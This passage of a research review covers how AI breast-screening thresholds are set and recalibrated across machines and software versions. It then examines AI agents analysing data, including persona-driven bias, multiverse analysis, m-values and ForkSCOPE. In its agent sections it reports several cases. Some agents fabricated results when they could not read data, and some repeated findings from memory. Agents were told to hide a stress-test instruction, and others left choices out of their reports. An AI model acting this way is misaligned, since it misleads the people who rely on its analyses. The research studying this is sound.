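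Transpara, from ScreenPoint Medical, scores each suspicious area from 1 to 100 and the whole examination from 1 to 10. It also has a threshold for marking areas on the image. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes an older version in which the default threshold was 60 and users could change it.

A high score can count as one reader's vote for recall, trigger a second human reading, or send the images to the panel even though both readers saw nothing suspicious. A second reading takes about a minute of a specialist's time, while a recall means further tests and often days of worry, so a threshold that works well for one action may be far too low for another.

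### A preset threshold in Aberdeen

Researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia on the mammograms of 55,916 women whom the local service had screened between April 2016 and March 2019. At the vendor's preset threshold of 0.1117, the software would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but its threshold was wrong for these images. The vendor had never evaluated Mia on the model of machine used in Aberdeen, although it had calibrated the software on several makes, including an older model from the same manufacturer.

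The researchers gave the vendor a sample of local mammograms, and the vendor calculated a new threshold of 0.2938. This exposed a second problem, a sudden jump in the share of women flagged on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. Data stored with the images showed that each jump followed an update to the X-ray machine's own software. Mia flagged 8.3% to 13.2% of women a month before the update and 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards. Nobody had changed Mia, and the first human reader's recall rate stayed in much the same range.

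The vendor then supplied two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from before the update and 0.4319 for later ones. On 45,444 mammograms that the vendor had not used for recalibration, the share flagged fell from 48.3% to 13.0%. Of the 303 cancers that screening had found, the software flagged 277 with the new thresholds, compared with 298 before. It therefore missed 21 more cancers but raised 16,012 fewer false alarms, or about 762 fewer for each additional missed cancer. The 13.0% flagged was still above the 9% that the UK programme treats as the limit for recall, so the software was better suited to working with human readers than to deciding alone.

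### Later tests on other machines

In 2023, the Aberdeen service used a newer version of Mia in GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vendor advised recalibrating first, but time and governance constraints prevented it. The researchers instead used thresholds from the older local data, and the service paused all changes to its X-ray machines. At the threshold in live use, Mia flagged 14.6% of women, close to the earlier 13.0%. The old thresholds still worked fairly well, but a service can't postpone machine updates indefinitely.

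In GEMINI, readers re-examined 1,345 women whom the software had flagged but routine reading had not. They recalled 55 and found 11 more cancers. A stricter threshold would have found ten of the 11 and added 4% to the reading work instead of 6%. GEMINI compared 17 combinations of thresholds and workflows. The main one found 10.4% more cancers and could have cut readings by up to 31%. Another would have cut readings by 44% but missed one cancer that routine reading had found. A service therefore has to choose its threshold and workflow together.

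Google's system also needed different thresholds on newer images. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first ran it on the old mammograms of 115,973 women from five UK services. It flagged 6.3% of women imaged on an older machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one, the type of machine used in Aberdeen. From late 2023, the team ran the system silently at 12 London sites across two screening services, with thresholds based on mammograms from around 2016. After two weeks it was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

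The team raised both thresholds, aiming to flag no more than two percentage points above the first reader's recall rate. First readers recalled 4.7% of women at both services, so the target was at most 6.7%. The share of women flagged fell to 6.7% at one service but only to 10.0% at the other. Two weeks were enough to show that the system flagged too many women, but the whole London test included only 73 cancers, too few to show reliably how many the higher thresholds would miss.

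Recalibration can also fail. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested ProFound AI, which gives scores from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme with three kinds of machine. The study compared a single threshold of 23 with a separate threshold for each machine.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
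| Women flagged, common threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity, common threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Women flagged, own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity, own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Sensitivity of human double reading | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

Separate thresholds cut the overall share flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of cancers flagged from 109 to 111 out of 130. But on the Philips machine, the software still missed eight of 35 cancers, while the human readers had missed two. These numbers are small, and the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same data, which tends to make results look better than they would on new data. Still, a service has good reason not to use this software on that machine until someone has retrained or adapted it.

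The programme and its radiologists had not known that scores differed between machines. The median score for screen-detected cancers was 28 on the Philips machine and 75 on the Siemens machine. A radiologist who has learned from Siemens images that 28 is a fairly low score could wrongly dismiss a cancer on a Philips image.

The effect occurs in more than one product. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, set thresholds for three AI systems on Swedish images from one manufacturer's machines and applied them to images from another's. Thresholds set on GE images raised the false positive rate on Philips images by 63% to 442%, depending on the system. Thresholds set on Philips images lowered the false positive rate on GE images by 39% to 78%, but the systems also found 13% to 33% fewer cancers. A screening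 service that made this second mistake might take its low recall rate as a sign of good performance.

A local sample can also produce a poor threshold if it doesn't represent the women being screened. In the Swedish study, setting thresholds using only women aged 40 to 49 made the false positive rate in the full population 130% to 232% higher than using a representative sample.

### When the AI software changes

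In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The older version gave 10.1% of them the top score of 10, and the newer version gave 10.7% that score. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, so the newer version was clearly better on average.

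After the update, the share of interval cancers with a score of 10 hardly changed, going from 45.0% to 44.5%. But of the 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to a score of 10 and 24 moved down from it. If a programme gives extra attention only to examinations with a score of 10, an update can therefore change which women benefit while the overall figures stay almost the same. All these images came from one model of X-ray machine, so the update could have a different effect with other machines.

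### What the large trials tested

The Swedish MASAI trial used a fixed rule based on Transpara's scores. Examinations with a score of 10 went to two readers and the rest to one. The software also marked suspicious areas for the readers. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI arrangement passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.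 Reading work fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

This is strong evidence for the arrangement that the trial tested, including its threshold. The reduction in work depends on the share of examinations that score 10. If the share is 10%, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer. If another site's machines push the share up to 30%, the reduction is only 35%. Unusually low scores are more dangerous, because more women with cancer then get only one reader, and the service sees only that its workload has fallen.

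The results for interval cancers and sensitivity also apply only to the threshold and software that were tested. MASAI finished enrolling women in December 2022, two years before the newer Transpara version in the Norwegian study became available to clinics. Larsen's results make it plausible that the newer version would do at least as well, but no randomised trial has shown this. The AUROC can also vary between machines, and the Aberdeen result shows that a good AUROC is weak evidence that a particular threshold will work well.

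Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, also fixed its threshold in advance. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that any examination scoring above the threshold went to the consensus panel, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower. The average result is encouraging, but a new site would still need to check how many women the software flags on images from its own machines.

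### Ways to choose the value

A service can aim for a fixed recall rate, as the London team did. Staff can measure the rate within weeks, and they know how many women their clinics can see. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that the threshold for Google's system was fitted to each centre's recall rate on 10,000 local cases, and that the developer said it would do the same before clinical use. But a recall rate does not measure missed cancers. If the Swiss programme had chosen a threshold that flagged the same share of women on every machine, the Philips results would have looked normal.

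Setting the threshold to reach a fixed sensitivity directly controls the share of cancers missed, but it requires far more data. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. At the detection rate in their London test, a service would need to screen 19,000 to 25,000 women to find that many.

The target also depends on which cancers it includes. In the Swedish data, radiologists caught 93% of the cancers diagnosed within one year of screening, but only 54% of those diagnosed within three years. Software set to detect 90% of the first group would detect a much smaller share of the second.

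Other methods weigh the two errors against each other at a set rate. Blum and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. The index gives a percentage point of each equal weight. In the Swiss data, one point of sensitivity was 1.3 women with cancer and one point of the false positive rate was 225 women without it. Using the index therefore meant treating one missed cancer as equal to about 173 false alarms, though nobody had explicitly chosen that ratio.

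A programme can instead state openly how many unnecessary recalls it would accept to find one more cancer. The cost formula then gives a threshold for calibrated scores, but Kelly and colleagues found that their model's scores were not perfectly calibrated.

Net benefit avoids this difficulty because it uses counts of what happened at each threshold:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of women, TP the number of cancers flagged and FP the number of false alarms. The value t is the probability of cancer at which recall is only just worthwhile. If people would accept 500 unnecessary recalls to find one more cancer, t is 1/501 and t/(1 − t) is 1/500.

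In Aberdeen, the software with local thresholds flagged 277 cancers and produced 5,619 false alarms among 45,444 women. At 500 false alarms to one cancer, the false alarms offset 11.2 cancers, leaving 265.8, or 5.85 per 1,000 women. The table applies the same calculation to the preset threshold (298 cancers and 21,631 false alarms) and to the first human reader (261 cancers and 2,185 false alarms).

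| Unnecessary recalls accepted per extra cancer | Preset threshold | Local thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.80 | 4.86 | 5.26 |
| 500 | 5.61 | 5.85 | 5.65 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 5.97 | 5.70 |

A different option does best in each row. The human reader does best up to a ratio of about 215, the local thresholds from there to about 762, and the preset threshold above that. People who disagree about the threshold can therefore see whether they disagree about the software or about how bad a missed cancer is.

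The table counts only cancers that screening had found, which favours the human reader. With the local thresholds, Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers. Counting all 47 would raise its net benefit in the first row from 4.86 to 5.90, above the human reader's. However, further tests would probably not have found all of them at the time. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* weighs errors in a similar way for "rule-out" thresholds, which let software clear low-scoring mammograms without a radiologist.

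The exchange rate can also come from doctors' past decisions. Schurz and colleagues chose thresholds at which the software would have found cancers at the same rate as two radiologists. This keeps the new system close to a balance the programme already accepts, without anyone having to assign a numerical value to a missed cancer. But it also copies habits that perhaps nobody approved. Recall rates at the five services in Kelly's study ranged from 3.2% to 4.9%, and London's readers became less inclined to recall healthy women between 2016 and 2023, so the threshold would depend on whose decisions the programme used and from which year.

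Net benefit at several stated ratios is the most informative basis for choosing the threshold, because it shows both the value judgement and its effect. A recall target is still useful for keeping recalls within what the clinics can handle and for noticing early when something changes.

### Whether each woman should have her own threshold

Each of these methods sets one threshold for many women. Creel, Plutynski and Birch (2022) argue in *Clinical Decisions Using AI Must Consider Patient Values* that built-in thresholds are ethically problematic because patients differ in their attitudes to false positives and false negatives. One woman may want every suspicious spot checked, while another may fear an unnecessary biopsy more than a small risk of a missed cancer.

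Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes three designs. In the usual one, the software recommends follow-up when the probability of cancer exceeds a fixed threshold, often chosen by programmers, and the doctor sees neither the threshold nor the probability. In the second, the software sets a personal threshold from the patient's answers to a questionnaire. The paper favors the third, in which the software reports the probability, much as Jeffrey in the 1950s wanted scientists to do, and the doctor decides with the patient's wishes in mind. Patient focus groups at two US universities also rejected designs that left the doctor out.

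This proposal suits a consultation better than a screening programme. A reader spends about a minute on each woman's images and never meets her, so nobody discusses her wishes before the recall decision. The programme could send every woman a questionnaire, but many would not answer, and it would still have to choose a threshold for those who didn't.

One woman's choice also affects others, because clinics have limited places. If one woman in five in Aberdeen had chosen the vendor's preset threshold, the share flagged would have risen from 13% to about 20%, and women with cancer might have waited longer for their tests. Personal thresholds would also make monitoring harder. A rise in recalls could come from a change in a machine or in women's answers, and with so few cancers it would be hard to tell which.

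These are good reasons for a common threshold at the recall stage, but they don't make it neutral. A woman who would accept 1,000 unnecessary recalls per cancer and one who would accept 100 would each have reason to object to a threshold based on 500. The programme should therefore ask women what they think before it decides, and explain its decision to those who disagree. The design of the GEMINI study took account of the preferences of women attending screening. After a recall, when a woman and her doctor discuss whether she should have a biopsy, her own attitude to risk can and should count for much more.

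Applying the same policy at every site may also require different thresholds. The Swiss programme's single threshold of 23 flagged about 91% of cancers on the Siemens machine but 66% on the Philips one. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold is easier to run and interpret, and suggest that programmes could use the same machines at every site. Until programmes do that, women will get more equal treatment if each machine has its own threshold.

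### A local parameter review

A screening service that wants to make this decision openly could proceed as follows:

1. Record the current threshold, the action it triggers and who chose it. List the version of the AI software, and the model and software version of every X-ray machine. Name one person or committee as the owner of the threshold.
2. Collect local mammograms that represent the women and machines now in use, with enough follow-up to include interval cancers. Set some aside for testing and don't give their outcomes to the vendor.
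3. Test a range of thresholds. For each, report the women flagged, cancers found, cancers missed and extra readings, separately for each machine and software version. Calculate net benefit at several exchange rates.
4. Approve a threshold for each machine and write down the reasons, including the exchange rate and the alternatives rejected. If no threshold gives acceptable results on a machine, don't use the software there.
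5. Run the software silently for a few weeks, then monitor it in use. Decide in advance how large a change in the share flagged will trigger an investigation.
6. Reopen the decision after any change to the AI software, the X-ray machines or their software, and after any large change in who attends.

Small services will struggle with the second and third steps because they see too few cancers. A national body could pool the data for each type of machine and publish tested ranges, much as ClinGen did for genetic software. Each service would then only have to check that its own machines perform as expected.

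For the fifth step, suppose a machine screens 250 women a week and the software usually flags 13% of them. Chance alone will make the weekly figure vary between about 9% and 17%. A jump like the one in Aberdeen would be obvious in the first week, but the service would need more than four weeks of data to measure the rate to within two percentage points. Interval cancers can take up to three years to appear, so the owner of the threshold should also set a date for a later review.

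The last step depends on whether the update is to the AI software or to an X-ray machine. Before installing a new version of the AI software, a service can run both versions on stored mammograms, as the Norwegian researchers did. This test won't work for an update to an X-ray machine, because the machine's old software produced the stored images. The service could instead update one machine first and compare the AI scores for its images with those from the other machines, or take images of an artificial breast before and after the update. De Vries and colleagues suggest such test objects for routine monitoring. Readers should work without the AI software on images from the updated machine until the new scores have been checked.

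## AI agents that choose how to analyse data

An AI agent that analyses data is a program in which a language model writes code, runs it, reads the output and revises the code until it has an answer. During the run it decides which records to exclude, how to group people, which other variables to adjust for and where to set thresholds. Because the agent makes these choices during the run, and may make different ones in a second run on the same data, nobody can find, test and approve them in advance. A service can do that with breast-screening software, which applies one threshold to every mammogram until someone changes it.

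Suppose a hospital manager asks an agent whether patients who wait longer for surgery have more complications. The agent has to decide what counts as a long wait, which complications to include and what to do about patients who cancelled. With seven such choices, each with three sensible options, the agent could carry out 2,187 different analyses, of which the manager receives one.

Human researchers disagree in the same way. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a 2018 project in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* reports a larger test, which took one claim from each of 100 published studies. At least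 five researchers independently reanalysed the data behind each claim, and only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance.

One response is multiverse analysis, running all or many defensible versions of an analysis and reporting how the conclusion varies. Researchers used to have to write a long list of versions by hand or involve dozens of teams. Agents make it easy to run many versions, which also makes it easier to report only the most convenient one.

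### Five sets of instructions for the same data

Bertran and colleagues ran a version of the 2018 project with agents. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and a definition of the quantity to estimate, and chose everything else itself. The first dataset was the original one on red cards. The second came from a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the agents used it to test whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. The third was a series of US election surveys, which they used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely.

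The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each model worked under five sets of instructions, which the researchers call personas. The first was neutral, the second suggested that the hypothesis was probably false, and the third suggested that it was probably true. The fourth told the agent to search exhaustively for the most supportive analysis it could defend. The fifth pushed harder for a supportive result and described the exercise as a stress test, but added, "Do not mention this anywhere in your report."

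An AI auditor then read the full record of each run, including the code. This was necessary because, in early trials, some agents could not open the data file and confidently reported invented results, while others repeated the published red-card finding from memory. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed the audit.

The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analyst models. Its runs were rejected least often (18%, compared with 26% to 48% for the others). That model may have been the best analyst, but an AI auditor could also be lenient towards work that resembles its own. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the verdicts and found no disagreement large enough to change the conclusions.

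Among the analyses that passed the audit, the share supporting the hypothesis was higher when the agent was given the most confirmation-seeking persona than when it was given the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. The audit had narrowed these gaps by rejecting more than half of the runs under the two confirmation-seeking personas, compared with just over a fifth of the runs under the others.

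Most of the gap came from agents told to look for support for the hypothesis. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was probably true or false changed the results only modestly. A user who mentions in passing what she expects to find is therefore less likely to skew the analysis than one who keeps asking for a stronger result. But someone who reads only the final report can't tell which kind of user requested it. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with their code and data.

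### Agents that had only a belief

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a stated belief alone could influence an agent's analysis. They used four disputed questions, about immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent received a short paragraph stating a belief about the question and a request to analyse the data rigorously, but no instruction to find a particular result.

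For each of the four questions, 20 agents held one belief and 20 held the opposing one, for 160 agents in all. Each agent fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, reviewing its earlier results before each new round. It then chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. On all four questions, the findings tended to agree with the agents' beliefs.

For immigration, the researchers could compare the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same surveys and stated their own views. The teams estimated how support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Estimates from teams with pro- and anti-immigration views differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap (calculated before rounding).

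The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs still differed by 0.8 points, and this gap must have come from how they analysed the data.

The 72% figure doesn't show that agents behave like human researchers. The two sides differed far more among the agents, with a gap of 5.7 in the Z statistic, compared with 0.6 among the human teams. The Z statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and conventionally counts as significant beyond about 2 in either direction. The personas were also artificial. The agents were instructed to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible and were reminded of their perspective at the start of every round, which few real users would do.

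These reminders and the ten rounds may explain why belief had a larger effect here than in the work by Bertran and colleagues. Agents with opposing beliefs produced nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they kept revising.

Disagreement on this scale may not be typical either. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as "methodologically diverse" but "empirically consistent", so different methods need not lead to different results. Developers have also released newer models since these experiments, which might resist a user's slant better or search more effectively for the result the user wants. They would still have to choose among defensible analyses, because the number of such analyses depends on the data and the question, not on the model.

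### How two measures of immigration gave opposite answers

The agents' logs make it possible to trace the disagreement about immigration to particular choices. The dataset included measures of migrant stock, the share of residents born abroad, and migrant flow, the movement of people in and out of a country over a period. The question was how "immigration" affects support for welfare, and either measure is a reasonable reading of that word.

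The choice between a stock and a flow measure affected the answer more than any other. After adjusting for the other choices, Miao and colleagues found that using a stock measure multiplied the odds of a positive result by 0.11, while using a flow measure multiplied them by 5.3. If the odds were otherwise even, about 10% of analyses using stocks would find that immigration raises support for welfare, compared with 84% of those using flows.

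Two agents also interpreted the same early result differently. Each had fitted a simple model to all the countries together and found that places with more immigrants had slightly less support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration views treated this as evidence for them. The other treated lasting differences between countries as a possible explanation, so it added country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself at other times.

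Many statisticians would approve of the second agent's caution, and the method it chose did not generally favour its belief, since country fixed effects made a positive result slightly less likely across all the agents' analyses. But the belief seems to have affected whether the agent accepted its first answer or kept looking. Agents with pro-immigration views also had about twice the odds of trying flow measures as agents with anti-immigration views.

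Either agent could describe its measure and model accurately in a report. The reader would know that the agent used flows, for example, but would have no reason to think that using stocks might have reversed the conclusion.

### Exploration and selection

Miao and colleagues separated two ways a belief can affect a finding: through the choice of which models to try (exploration) and the choice of which one to report (selection). They measured exploration by how much the average gap between the two sides grew from the first round to the tenth, and selection by how much it grew further from the tenth round to the final reports.

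For example, if the gap is 0.1 points in the first round, 0.9 in the tenth and 2.0 in the final reports, exploration accounts for 0.8 points and selection for 1.1. In the actual experiment, both contributed substantially on all four questions.

A reviewer can check for selection by comparing the reported model with the other 99 to see whether it is unusual. This check is not enough, because exploration affects the other 99 too. If an agent has spent nine rounds on flow measures, a positive result will look typical in its log. The reviewer therefore also needs to know what an agent with a different starting point would have tried.

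### What reviewers missed

Most of these one-sided findings passed review. An AI reviewer running on GPT-5.4 accepted 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and the comparisons above use only those. The reviewer saw the research question and a summary of the method, much like one in a published paper, but not the 99 models that the agent had left out. Another agent had already checked each analysis and fixed any faulty calculation of statistical uncertainty.

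Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics assessed 40 of the analyses on the same terms, with three reviewers per analysis, and were not told that AI agents had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers accepted the analysis in 31 of the 40 cases (78%). But reviewers often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

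The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, with an agreement score of 0.52. A reviewer that accepted everything would have agreed on 31. The AI review is therefore weak evidence that any particular analysis is sound. There is better evidence that opposing findings can both look acceptable, because the human reviewers accepted analyses from both sides of every question.

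### Language models that turn text into categories

A language model can affect a conclusion before the statistical analysis begins. Researchers now ask models to sort speeches, news articles or interview answers into categories, then analyse the labels as data. The prompt defines the category in words, and the model applies that definition to thousands of texts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines how the choice of model and prompt can alter the conclusions researchers draw from the labels.

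A high accuracy score doesn't rule this out. For example, a model might classify 1,000 speeches from each of two parties, with 200 hostile speeches on each side. It finds 90% of the hostile speeches in both parties, but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless speeches from the first party and 10% from the second, whose politicians are more sarcastic.

| | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile speeches flagged | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
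| Harmless speeches flagged | 40 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Total labelled hostile | 220 | 260 |

The model labels 92% of the speeches correctly. The parties are equally hostile, but a standard test on the model's labels finds that the second party is significantly more hostile (p = 0.04). If another prompt reduced the second party's false positive rate to 5%, the measured difference would disappear. A researcher who tried both prompts could pick the result she preferred and truthfully report high accuracy either way.

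The remedy is to have people label a random sample of speeches from each party and compare the model's error rates between them. This takes more work than a single accuracy check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%, the researcher would need more than 400 harmless speeches from each party. An agent that both labels the text and analyses the labels makes these labelling choices as well as the statistical ones.

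### Keeping a record of what the agent did

The simplest remedy is a decision log, a record of every analysis the agent ran and every choice it made. Miao and colleagues had their agents save the code, results and reasons for each model, along with labels for seven kinds of choice, such as the outcome measure, the countries included and the variables adjusted for. Baker, Cain and colleagues warn in *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure* (2026) that agents improvising on a researcher's own computer leave no verifiable record, and argue for moving this work to public computing systems that record every action so that others can examine it.

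Asking an agent to describe its own choices is not enough, because written reports omit some of them. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared the code from the red-card project with the accompanying reports. The reports alone were enough to recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. Between 7% and 9% of decisions were "silent", meaning that they were in the code but not in the report.

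The silent share is uncertain because a language model did the matching. In one comparison, the share roughly doubled when a different model read the same material. The finding is still a good reason to build the log from the code and its output, and to treat the agent's explanation as a guide to the log.

A complete log can also be too long to use. The immigration experiment alone produced more than 6,000 analyses. Unless someone organises such a log, readers will struggle to find the important choices among the trivial ones, as they would in the 1927 manual with its millions of combinations for a death certificate.

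### Comparing one result with thousands

A multiverse report organises the log by result. It usually contains a specification curve, a chart that arranges the estimates from lowest to highest and shows below each one the choices that produced it. For immigration, Miao and colleagues charted the 4,392 analyses that remained after basic checks and AI review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate, and the median estimate was a 0.17 percentage point fall in support for welfare.

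The 71% is not the probability that immigration reduces support for welfare, because all the analyses used the same surveys, and agents that chose flow measures more often would have produced a different percentage. The range of results is more useful than the 71%, since defensible analyses produced estimates from strongly negative to significantly positive. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95% confidence interval, so a reader who saw only that interval would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

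In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to open-ended questions by showing users the assumptions behind a language model's answer and letting users change them.

Miao and colleagues also propose a number, the m-value, that measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. They estimate it with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap:

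1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, and a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data and log every model they fit.
3. AI reviewers remove the analyses with major errors.
4. The researcher finds the share of the remaining analyses with a result at least as low as the reported one, and the share with a result at least as high. The m-value is twice the smaller share.

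In symbols, for a reported result t and a result T from one of the agents' analyses,

m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}

One human team had reported a strongly negative effect of immigration, with a Z statistic of −12.2. Only about 66 (1.5%) of the 4,392 analyses by agents were at least as negative, so the team's result had an m-value of 0.03. The m-value compares a result with those from other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value measures how surprising the data would be under a single analysis if there were no effect.

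If human researchers had reported typical analyses from this collection, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5% of 897 results. Among the researchers' statistically significant results, the share was 40%, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

A low m-value is also consistent with researchers having ideas the agents lacked. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent had tried. A researcher who thought of an unusual but better method could get an m-value of 0.01 without selecting anything. A low m-value is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, but it doesn't by itself show that the result is wrong.

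A high m-value does not make a conclusion secure either. In the immigration data, the middle 95% of the agents' Z statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9. A researcher who reported −3 would have a highly significant result and an unremarkable m-value, although other defensible analyses of the same data give a significant result in the opposite direction. Researchers should therefore report this range next to the m-value.

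The m-value depends on choices that a reader may not see, including the personas, the list of choices that the agents must vary, and the standard for removing an analysis. Leaving out the agents with pro-immigration views would shift the collection towards negative results and make a negative finding look more typical. Miao and colleagues rebuilt the collection with agents running on a different company's model, and the human results ranked in almost the same order by m-value (a correlation of 0.93). This suggests that the m-value doesn't depend much on the model, but it doesn't test the other choices.

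Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value is meaningful only if the researcher fixes and reports the whole procedure. But the procedure is affordable. An agent took about 15 minutes and $1.68 to fit its 100 models, and the full collection for immigration cost about $100. Every later claim about the same question and data can use that collection.

### Comparing individual choices

The m-value shows that a result is unusual but not which choice made it so. ForkSCOPE, the system developed by Balaji and colleagues, compares the choices themselves. It works from the code that analysts wrote, without a list of expected choices, in four main steps:

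1. It divides each script into lines that make a decision and lines that don't, and links each decision to any sentence about it in the written report.
2. It groups decisions that do the same thing, however differently the analysts described them.
3. It collects the alternative answers to one question into a "fork". The test is whether a competent analyst could do both in the same script. She can adjust for a player's age and also for his position, so those belong to different forks. But she has to either drop the players without a skin-tone rating or estimate the missing ratings, so those two options form a single fork.
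4. It shows a person each fork with the underlying code, and leaves uncertain groupings for that person to settle.

Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of the red-card analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and to 19 by human teams. It found 317 forks, most of them rare. Only 17 appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses and also divided the analysts to any real extent. A reviewer with limited time could start with those 17.

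The comparison also showed that a fixed checklist leaves out many decisions. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the same agents' decisions into 21 categories, but a third of the 1,120 decisions fitted none of them. ForkSCOPE found at least 91% of the decision points on their curated list, but 60% of the decision points it encountered most often were not on that list, and some of these appeared in more than half of the analyses. Open-ended generation also revealed behaviour that few people would think to put on a checklist, such as an agent switching off all warning messages or trying out models in code that it did not hand over.

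Small choices of this kind can affect the conclusion. The method for calculating standard errors was most strongly associated with whether an analysis supported the hypothesis about referees. The treatment of players with no skin-tone rating and of the middle category, "medium", also mattered. These are only associations, because nobody assigned the choices at random. Together, the analysis choices predicted just 29% of the variation in verdicts.

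According to Balaji and colleagues, Bertran and colleagues' work also includes a case in which a decision outside the checklist changed the conclusion. Checklists clearly miss many decisions, and some of those decisions probably matter, but nobody has measured how many do.

Balaji and colleagues also had to prevent their system from helping people choose an analysis because it gives the result they want. The display shows which forks most influence the results but hides whether each option raises or lowers them. A reviewer can pick the option she finds most defensible at each fork before she learns which way it moves the results. This is a sensible answer to the sharpshooter problem in the DNA dispute, although the team has not yet tested it with users.

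A second run of ForkSCOPE from scratch reproduced all 40 forks that contained more than ten analyses. Rarer forks were less stable, and the total number of forks varied from about 281 to 317 on identical input. Organising the 223 analyses cost $804, or about $3.60 each, roughly twice what Miao and colleagues paid for an agent to fit 100 models. The tasks differ, but checking an analysis may well cost more than producing it.

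### Settling the important choices first

Repeated runs can also show which choices researchers need to specify before the real analysis starts. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the red-card project and let them decide whatever it left unstated. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own estimate, so the unstated choices had little effect in that case. If the estimates had been far apart, the researchers could have looked for the choices responsible and specified them.

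The hospital manager could do the same with surgical waiting times. She could have 20 agents analyse last year's records and look for the choices that change the answer. If the definition of a complication is one of them, the hospital's surgeons should decide it, write down their reasons and put the definition in the agents' instructions. This would be a parameter review, like the one a screening service can carry out for its threshold. Someone would still have to check in the code that each agent had followed the definition, and the hospital would need to run the real analysis several times to see how much the remaining choices matter.

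## What documentation rules require, and whether they expose these choices

The surgeons who define a complication for the hospital's AI agents would write down their reasons voluntarily, but some developers of AI tools are required by law to do something similar. The European Union's AI Act will require a technical file for every high-risk AI system. In the United States, since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

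### The technical file in the EU AI Act

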